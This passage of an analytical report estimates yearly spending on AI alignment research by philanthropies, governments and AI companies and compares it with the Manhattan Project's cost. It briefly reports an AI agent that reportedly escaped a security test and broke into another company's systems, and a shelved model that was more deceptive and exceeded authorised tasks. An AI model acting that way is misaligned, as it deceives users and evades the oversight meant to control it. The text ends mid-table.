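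GDP share is the right measure of how large an effort the country made. Spending $27.4 billion today would match the Manhattan Project's purchasing power but would use only 0.09% of one year's GDP, about a ninth of the original share. Matching that original share would take $259 billion. This would pay for more than nine Manhattan Projects at 2025 prices, so it is wrong to call $259 billion the project's "inflation-adjusted cost."

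The same multipliers apply to any part of the budget. Treating it all as 1944 dollars for simplicity, the $143.7 million spent on Los Alamos and on research and development becomes $2.1 billion with the deflator, $2.6 billion with the CPI and $19.7 billion as a share of GDP.

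## How much do philanthropies and governments spend on alignment?

Philanthropies committed roughly $70 million to $220 million to alignment research in 2025, out of about $566 million for AI safety as a whole. Their 2026 commitments, estimated the same way, are $230 million to $710 million, although funders will pay out much of that in later years. Governments spend far less, somewhere between $7 million and $90 million a year. The ranges are wide mainly because very few funders report alignment research separately, so an outsider has to decide which grants count as alignment research.

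### The philanthropic total

Manifund's funder bulletin is the most complete public list. The table shows its entries as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars, with the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | The compiler's estimate |
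| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A stated maximum for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | A plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
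| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | The compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 | €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Mostly money left over from the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Only SFF's 2026 figure comes from a finished round with a public list of recipients, and SFF has lowered that total by about $1.4 million since first publishing it. Some of the other entries could be wrong by a large amount.

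Estimates vary for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. An earlier version of the Manifund bulletin estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the growth in Longview's running total during the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The current entry is $200 million, the goal in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Its 2025 figures also vary. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reported over $50 million directed that year, but this included work on nuclear weapons. A staff member later put the figure at over $60 million, and a job posting put it at over $75 million for all causes.

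The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, with more to follow. By November it had not published a list of those grants. AI resilience covers defenses against biological and cyber attacks, the effects of AI on young people, and what the foundation calls "AI model safety", which is the only part likely to include alignment research.

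Even so, the total has clearly grown. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put that year's spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. Both estimates are too old to show current spending, and they covered more than alignment.

### The basis for Coefficient's $1 billion

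Coefficient accounts for 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and 54% of its total for 2026, so an error in its figure would matter more than an error in all the smaller entries combined. The bulletin's $1 billion figure comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient, expected Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. He expected additional grants from other donors whom Coefficient advises.

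In a hiring notice from the same spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) used the same figure more broadly, saying it was allocating around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. It had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September, so by that definition at most about $850 million would be left for AI.

The latest statement supports the narrower reading. In its September update, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. It reported biosecurity separately. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

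An outsider can trace only about half of the $1 billion to particular grants. Coefficient's two public grant lists showed $287 million for 2026 in the bulletin's November update. According to Manifund, they left out three large grants that Coefficient had announced:

- $160 million to Resolution, the new name of the alignment nonprofit Sequent
- more than $70 million to Redwood Research
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety

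These bring the traceable total to about $527 million. The missing half may consist of grants that Coefficient has made but not published and grants it expected to make by the end of the year.

Much of this money will also pay for work after 2026. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $68 million for three. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Together these three grants add $188 million to Coefficient's commitments but pay for only about $83 million of work a year. Part of the grant to Resolution may never be paid, because $52 million of it depends on hiring targets and computing needs, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*.

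The total should exclude money that donors hope to give. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists want to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, as grants or investments. Most of this money has no recipient yet.

### How much of it goes to alignment

The bulletin's $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself reports a narrower total of $351 million, of which its technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants. The same team gave $46 million in 2024.

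The $157 million is the best available upper limit on what Coefficient gave to alignment research in 2025, but it includes work that many people would leave out. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), Jake Mendel, a member of the team, describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and the researcher and a colleague eventually received $1 million to start a project on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Mendel thinks this could help defend computer systems, which is ordinary security work, and could also make it harder for AI models to cheat on their tasks, which is close to alignment.

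Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, make a much bigger difference. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) quotes a count in which 68% of $28 million in technical safety grants that Coefficient had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. If the same share of the $157 million in 2025 went to them, only about $50 million went to everything else, such as training methods, alignment theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

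That is probably too low, for two reasons. First, some evaluations, such as tests of whether a model deceives its developers, are part of alignment research. Second, the mix of grants has probably changed since 2024. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that the team would have made fewer and less effective grants for theory and interpretability if Mendel had not joined.

The other funders rarely publish a breakdown, so the table below assumes that they divided their money as Coefficient did.

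| What counts, in 2025 | Coefficient | All funders in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the bulletin lists | $409 million | $566 million |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | $486 million |
| Technical safety only | $157 million | $217 million |
| Technical safety without evaluations and benchmarks | $50 million | $69 million |

This assumption is generous to several of the smaller funders. Astralis mainly supports governance and international cooperation. Macroscopic works on preventing misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and AI welfare (whether AI systems' interests matter morally). Longview's AI team has funded policy advocacy and research on digital sentience. Schmidt Sciences is an exception, since its $10 million for 2025 went to 27 research projects in AI safety science.

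*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that year by what they work on, and found that about $29 million of $34 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The AI total covers a good deal of policy, since the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who funded SFF's grants that year, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

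A fund with "AI safety" in its name may also pay for work that isn't about alignment. The AI Safety Fund, run by an association of AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant supported alignment work at Apollo Research, which was building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Another went to the California Institute of Technology, which was using AI to detect dangerous proteins, a project outside alignment.

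*PSA* uses a much stricter definition, counting only work on aligning superintelligent AI. By that definition, the grant to Resolution could make up most of the 2026 total.

### Money counted twice

Some of the bulletin's funders give money to one another, so its total can count the same money twice. The compiler projects that BlueDot will give about $11 million in 2026, some or all of which may come from Coefficient, its largest known donor. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million into the Transformative AI Fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund. Removing all these amounts would lower the 2026 total by about $17 million, or 1%. Moskovitz also gave $29 million through SFF's main round and pledged about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient included those gifts in its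 own total, the overlap would rise to about $51 million, still under 3%.

Double counting is much more serious when recipients' figures are added to funders' figures. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Adding that money to the bulletin's $566 million would count most of it twice.

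Investments can also appear under two causes. Manifund reports that when Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy work could affect. A list could therefore count the cash as AI or biosecurity funding and the shares as a donation to global health, although the donors spent the money only once.

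Adding up what recipients spend would give an independent check. In spring 2026, MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, commissioned a survey of every organization working on AI safety, which included their staff and yearly spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a post by the contractor who gathered the data, describes the difficulties of counting. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient administer grants, but it also works on risks unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial trains young researchers in many fields and may devote 10% to 25% of its effort to AI. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results in a formal report later in 2026.

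Until then, the closest substitute is Trace, a database of individual grants. It tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2007, but Manifund (2026), which runs it, warns that AI assigned most of its cause labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace is therefore useful for finding grants but a weak basis for separating alignment from the rest of AI safety.

### What governments fund

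Governments have set up several AI safety and AI security institutes, but these mostly test models, write guidance and advise officials. The clearest public program for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound. The first round drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One project at Stanford is studying how to make the results of AI training more predictable. Another, led by economists at Yale and MIT, applies the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

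OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million. Public bodies gave less than the remaining £21.4 million, because other companies and several philanthropies also contributed. The public backers include UK Research and Innovation, Canada's AI safety institute and an Australian government department. If public bodies gave half of the £21.4 million and the grants last two years, governments are paying about £5.4 million ($7 million) a year through the project. If they gave all of it, the figure would be $14 million a year.

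The UK institute's own budget is larger, at about £66 million a year as of 2025, but most of it pays for testing and other work outside alignment. Its capacity for alignment research shrank when members of its alignment team left for what is now the nonprofit Resolution. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. It aims to provide mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting, such as running an electricity grid. The program counts as alignment research only under a broad definition, because the guarantees come from checks around the system and may leave the system's aims unchanged.

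In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly tests models and develops standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024. A newer program called AI Forge is closer to alignment because it pays universities to study interpretability, control and the reliability of AI systems. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run it with the center's help. Manifund reports that AI Forge awards are about $1.5 million each over one year. At that size, ten awards a year would cost about $15 million.

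American public programs have also combined government and philanthropic money. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research across 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Coefficient. A count by type of funder should therefore attribute only $15 million to government.

Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for all of its work. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator. Founders Pledge describes it as the first body with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI, starting in August 2026. Japan's institute concentrates on guidance and testing methods. Enforcement and testing may make AI safer, but they aren't alignment research, so the estimates below include nothing for the EU AI Office or Japan's institute.

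| Program | Funding | Alignment research per year, low | Alignment research per year, high | Assumption behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million from all backers | $7 million | $14 million | Everything except OpenAI's share is public; two-year grants |
| UK AI Security Institute, other work | About £66 million a year | 0 | $22 million | A quarter goes to alignment |
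| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 0 | $20 million | All of it counts, spread over four years |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | 0 | $10 million | All of it counts, at the 2024 level |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | 0 | $15 million | Ten awards a year |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years | 0 | $7 million | All of it counts |
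| **Total** | | **$7 million** | **$88 million** | |

The low total almost certainly understates spending, since it leaves out all research by the institutes' own staff. The high total probably overstates it, since it counts the entire budgets of two institutes as alignment research. It also counts a little money twice, because Canada's institute and ARIA both contribute to the Alignment Project.

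### Why the Genesis Mission does not count

The US government is spending far more than this on a program that sounds related. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes federal commitments from more than 15 agencies but gives no time period for the money. The administration requested $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), an opinion piece by Suresh Garimella, who chairs an advisory subcommittee on the program. Garimella wants at least $3 billion a year from 2028.

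The money pays for using AI as a scientific tool. The White House lists 18 challenges for the program, none of which is about alignment. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the electricity grid, designing new materials and speeding up the design of weapons components.

Garimella does connect the program to safety, opening with an OpenAI agent that escaped from a security test and broke into another company's systems, and arguing that the Genesis Mission would show how to build AI with security and validation "designed in from the start". Some of that work might overlap with alignment. However, Garimella says the money would buy supercomputers, laboratories, quantum systems, networks, datasets and teams of scientists to use them, and gives no separate amount for alignment research. If the program published one, that amount would belong in the government total. Including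 the whole $1.2 billion would make the high estimate for governments more than fourteen times as large, almost entirely because of spending on other sciences.

### Low and high estimates

The philanthropic estimates for 2026 apply the 2025 shares to the bulletin's expected total of $1.85 billion. The low estimate counts 12% of all AI safety giving as alignment research, and the high estimate counts 38%. To turn commitments into yearly spending, the table assumes that every grant covers two years, starting in the year the funder made it, so half of the commitments from each of 2025 and 2026 pay for work in 2026.

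| Source of money | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies, committed in 2025 | $69 million | $217 million |
| Philanthropies, expected commitments in 2026 | $227 million | $711 million |
| Philanthropies, estimated spending in 2026 | $148 million | $464 million |
| Governments, estimated spending in a typical recent year | $7 million | $88 million |

These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment research. They also exclude donated computing power, such as the $250 million worth that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised over five years for safety and security research in the UK.

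Coefficient's largest grants suggest that the low estimate of 2026 commitments is too low. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute total about $188 million, excluding the conditional part of Resolution's money. The low estimate would leave only $39 million for all other alignment grants by the funders in the bulletin, less than Coefficient's technical team alone gave in 2024.

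## How much do AI companies spend on alignment?

AI companies probably spend between about $95 million and $3.2 billion a year on alignment research. The range is wide because no leading company appears to publish an alignment budget, so outsiders have to guess how many people do the work and how much computing power they use. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public removes some of the guesswork by showing the company's total spending on staff and computers.

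### What Anthropic's filing shows

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its operating expenses were about $17.0 billion. It spent $8.9 billion of that on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The remaining $4.9 billion or so covered all other expenses.

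These categories sort costs by what Anthropic bought. Pay for a researcher who studies deception in Claude, Anthropic's model, falls under personnel, along with pay for the sales staff. The chips that researcher uses fall under computing, along with the chips used to serve customers. Press accounts of the filing give no separate amount for alignment or safety.

Anthropic's legal form doesn't settle how much it spends on alignment either. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which Anthropic's *S-1* gives as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it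 wanted to sound like a normal company. If that is right, the filing may make the company's safety effort look smaller than it is.

Several large numbers in the filing are easy to misuse. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If 1% of that went to alignment, it would be about $9 billion in total but only about $450 million a year, because the commitments run for about two decades. The total also depends on the version of the filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the first version, and Anthropic added the $895.4 billion total a week later.

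An estimate based on capital spending, by contrast, would be too low because it would miss almost all of Anthropic's computing. Tully (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company spent only $482 million on lasting assets in the first half of 2026 because it rents most of its computers.

Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for matching employees' donations to charity, which Nolan (2026) describes as a non-cash cost in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The charge is larger than the total Manifund expects philanthropies to commit to AI safety in 2026. Some of the money may reach alignment groups, but the reported charge isn't split by cause. Any money that does reach them would count as philanthropic funding.

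### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI had not made a public filing of this kind when Anthropic did, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The headline figures don't give a separate amount for safety. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation are philanthropy and don't belong in the company's total.

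Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to publish alignment budgets. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, includes DeepMind's costs in its own accounts. Like Meta and Microsoft, it reports research and development spending as a single total for the whole business. That total covers phones, advertising software and much else, so it is too broad to give a useful upper limit on alignment spending.

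xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, doesn't appear to publish a figure either, and there may be little to report. The contractor who wrote *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* concluded that xAI "basically" has no safety team. This is one person's opinion, drawn almost entirely from public information, and it could miss people who do safety work under another job title.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. Its stated purpose is to build safe superintelligent AI, so one could count all of its spending as alignment or only the part spent on making the system safe. The same contractor found that the company had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, but had published little beyond a 217-word manifesto. It is unknown how much of the $3 billion the company has spent.

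Little information is available on company alignment budgets, so the best starting point is headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies have 90 in total, compared with 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The list does not include Microsoft, xAI or Safe Superintelligence.

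Readers of the post objected that its count misses a lot of people. One reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the post lists 10. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and companies probably employ many of them. Some of the post's figures may also be too high. It lists a Cambridge research center among non-technical groups with 25 FTEs, but a reader who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the center's work was relevant.

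### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the four years. That public promise would have provided the most important missing figure on company spending on alignment.

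The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account of what the team used, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name. Other teams at OpenAI also worked on safety, so the company's total safety spending was higher than what Superalignment received.

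Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have meant less than it seemed to. The 20% applied to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' computing power grows very fast. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a company with 100,000 chips set aside 20,000 for alignment and its total grew at that rate, those 20,000 chips would be about 5% of the total after one year and 1.4% after two. The promise also didn't specify whether the team would get its full share at once or a quarter of it each year.

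For these reasons, the estimate below does not count the pledge as spending. The 20% figure only shows how much one company said the problem deserved.

### Building an estimate

A company's alignment spending has two parts, staff and computing:

alignment spending = (staff × yearly cost per person) + (share of computing × yearly computing cost)

Anthropic is the best company to try it on, because it has published its total costs for both people and computing.

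The low case uses the 2025 count of 40 alignment staff at Anthropic. The high case assumes that alignment staff grew in line with the company. Anthropic's reported revenue per employee suggests that it had about 1,900 employees in September 2025, and it had 5,300 a year later. Growth at that rate would raise the alignment staff from 40 to about 112. If the 2025 count was also too low, by as much as the count for the Berkeley center was, the figure would be about 200.

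**Cost per person.** Anthropic's personnel expenses run at $6.3 billion a year, or nearly $1.6 million per employee, assuming an average of perhaps 4,000 employees in the first half of 2026. This is the high case, and much of it is company stock. Stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion over the year before, so at least that much of the half-year's $3.2 billion in personnel expenses was stock. Without stock, the cost is roughly $0.5 million per person, which is the low case. Whether to include stock depends on the purpose of the estimate, since stock uses up no cash but a nonprofit trying to hire the same researcher would have to compete with it.

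Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. Costs have risen since then, so this figure is conservative. The share that goes to alignment is unknown. The low case assumes 0.1%, which gives each researcher about as much in computing as in cash pay. The high case assumes 5%, a quarter of the share OpenAI promised.

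The last column starts from the low case and raises one input at a time to its high value.

| Anthropic, yearly rate in mid-2026 | Low case | High case | Low-case total if only this input rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment staff | 40 | 200 | $122 million |
| Cost per person | $0.5 million | $1.6 million | $86 million |
| Share of computing | 0.1% | 5% | $1,140 million |
| Staff cost | $20 million | $320 million | |
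| Computing cost | $22 million | $1,120 million | |
| **Total** | **$42 million** | **$1,440 million** | |

The estimate depends far more on the share of computing used for alignment than on anything else. Each percentage point adds $224 million a year, more than ten times the entire payroll in the low case. If Anthropic published that percentage, most of the uncertainty would disappear, even without knowing how many alignment researchers it employs or what it pays them.

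The low case is almost certainly too low, since it assumes that Anthropic hired no alignment researchers in a year when its workforce nearly tripled. A figure in the hundreds of millions seems most likely, but the published numbers don't rule out either end. The two totals are about 0.1% and 3.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses at the second quarter's rate.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 90 people at the four companies, 40 of them at Anthropic. If the other three spend as much per person as Anthropic does, the total is 2.25 times Anthropic's, or between $95 million and $3.2 billion. That assumption has some basis, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run very large amounts of computing, but they may divide it quite differently between alignment and other work. The total leaves out Safe Superintelligence. Counting all of its estimated 50 employees at the same cost per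 person would add $25 million to $80 million in pay, plus an unknown amount for computing.

### Work that serves both safety and the product

The estimate assumes that it is possible to tell which staff and computing a company devotes to alignment. This is often hard, because work that makes a model safer may also make it easier to sell.

Training from human feedback is the clearest example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had not had this training. The method makes a model do what its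 users intend, and it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

The same paper reports that the extra training for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into the original GPT-3. Companies now put far more into the later stages of training. If those stages took 10% of Anthropic's computing, counting all of it as alignment would add $2.2 billion a year to the company's total, more than everything in the high case.

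Other kinds of work have the same double use. This table uses invented costs for a company that spends a total of $600 million on all five.

| Work | Use for safety | Use for the product | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Makes the model follow instructions | Makes the model helpful to customers | $300 million |
| Misuse filters | Block requests for help with weapons or hacking | Protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity | $150 million |
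| Testing before release | Finds deception and dangerous abilities | Finds faults that would annoy customers | $100 million |
| Interpretability | May reveal aims that a model hides | Helps engineers trace errors | $30 million |
| Methods for overseeing more capable models | Prepares for systems that people can't easily check | Little use at present | $20 million |

This company could truthfully report spending $600 million on safety. Alignment spending is $450 million if it leaves out the misuse filters, which stop harmful requests even when a model is working as its developers intended. A skeptic who counts only work with little commercial use would put alignment spending at $20 million. The largest figure is thirty times the smallest, though none of them involves false accounting.

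There is a good argument for counting work that serves both safety and product goals. Research on making models do what people intend is alignment research by the ordinary definition, whatever the company's reason for funding it. Finding out why a model deceives its users teaches a researcher the same thing whether a safety team or a product team pays for the work. Leaving such work out would also penalize companies whose safety research succeeds, since spending on a method would drop out of the total once the method became useful to customers.

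People who would exclude product training point out that companies would pay for most of it anyway. Someone deciding where to give money wants to know how much goes to problems that customers won't pay to solve, and a total that includes $300 million of product training doesn't show that. Methods that work on present models may also fail on more capable ones. Training from human feedback depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as the work exceeds their own abilities.

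A workable compromise is to count research on a method but not its routine use. This would include the team that invents a better way to train from feedback, but not the raters and chips that apply it to each new model. Misuse filters, and the cost of running them on millions of conversations, would stay under AI safety. The Manhattan Project's accounts separated Los Alamos from the factories in a similar way, with the same weakness that some research always happens during production. Still, a company's alignment total would not grow just because it had more customers.

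### Delays and cancelled releases

Companies also make sacrifices for alignment that don't appear as spending. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

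The cost of the delay depends on how Anthropic uses the chips in the meantime and how many sales it loses because the model arrives later. The cost of the chips may be small, because smaller research projects are continuing and Anthropic can use spare chips to serve customers. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which Rijo notes cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the delay lets Anthropic rent less short-term computing, it could save some money.

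Lost sales could matter more. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. It would lose far less than that, because it will keep selling its existing models. But if releasing the new model later cost it 1% of that revenue, it would lose $77 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, so perhaps $40 million of the $77 million would be left after computing costs. That is about equal to the low estimate of its annual spending on alignment.

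The delay is also evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down on its own, at least briefly. A month earlier, in October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not do so and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. More costs of this kind may follow, because Anthropic warned in its amended filing that AI might soon speed up the company's progress enough to meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Rijo expects this to bring extra requirements.

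In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

OpenAI lost the training spending it couldn't reuse, along with any sales the model would have made before its replacement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was short, and some of the earlier work probably carried over. The decision also made commercial sense, since few businesses want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. Only part of the cost was therefore a sacrifice for safety, and OpenAI would have had trouble estimating how much.

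The cost of delaying or cancelling a release shouldn't be added to research spending. A six-week delay gives researchers more time before the next model exists, but it doesn't fund more researchers, and its cost depends on guesses about lost sales. Delays and cancelled releases are better listed separately, with their dates and stated reasons. A company with a small alignment budget that cancels an unsafe model may be doing more for safety than a company with a large budget that releases one.

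## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

In today's prices, the Manhattan Project cost 27 times as much as four years of alignment research on the low estimate of alignment spending, and a little under twice as much on the high one. As a share of the economy, it was many times larger on any estimate. But most of the money went to factories. The project's research alone probably cost less, in today's prices, than four years of alignment research at the 2026 rate.

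### One year of alignment spending

The low estimates for philanthropies, governments and AI companies add up to $0.25 billion a year, and the high estimates to $3.8 billion. Companies account for most of the difference, mainly because outsiders don't know how much of their computing power goes to alignment.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. The figure covers only one week and includes all safety work, not just alignment. It also leaves out the computing that serves customers, so safety work must take a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing.

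A middle estimate depends on two guesses: that research and development uses half of Anthropic's computing, and that half of the safety work is alignment. Alignment then takes 1.5% of the total (50% × 6% × 50%), or $336 million a year at the second-quarter rate of $22.4 billion. Adding 112 staff at $1 million each brings Anthropic's alignment spending to $448 million. Multiplying by 2.25, as earlier, gives about $1.0 billion for the four companies.

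The guess about research and development may be too low. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for AI companies to publish audited figures on how they use their computing. In its invented example, 64% goes to making models more capable and 4% to other research. Other research is then 6% of all research, in line with Anthropic's figure, but research as a whole takes up about two-thirds of computing instead of half.

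According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that the percentage does not directly measure the company's overall effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model. The estimate adds staff separately to account for this.

| Yearly spending | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | $148 million | $306 million | $464 million |
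| Governments | $7 million | $48 million | $88 million |
| AI companies | $95 million | $1,008 million | $3,240 million |
| **Total** | **$0.25 billion** | **$1.4 billion** | **$3.8 billion** |

The middle figures for philanthropies and governments are halfway between the low and high ones. The low total is best treated as a minimum, because it assumes that alignment gets 0.1% of Anthropic's computing. If research uses half of the company's computing, that would make alignment only about a thirtieth of its safety work.

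All three totals may already be out of date. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's computing costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, the middle total would be about $2.0 billion.

### The matched comparisons

The project's accounts through 1945 cover roughly four years, so the table compares its totals with four years of alignment spending at the 2026 rate ($1.0 billion, $5.6 billion or $15.2 billion). It compares the project's peak year with one year of alignment spending. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a result below 1 means alignment spending is larger.

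| Manhattan Project | Alignment | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, GDP deflator | Four years | 27.4 ÷ 1.0 = 27 | 27.4 ÷ 5.6 = 4.9 | 27.4 ÷ 15.2 = 1.8 |
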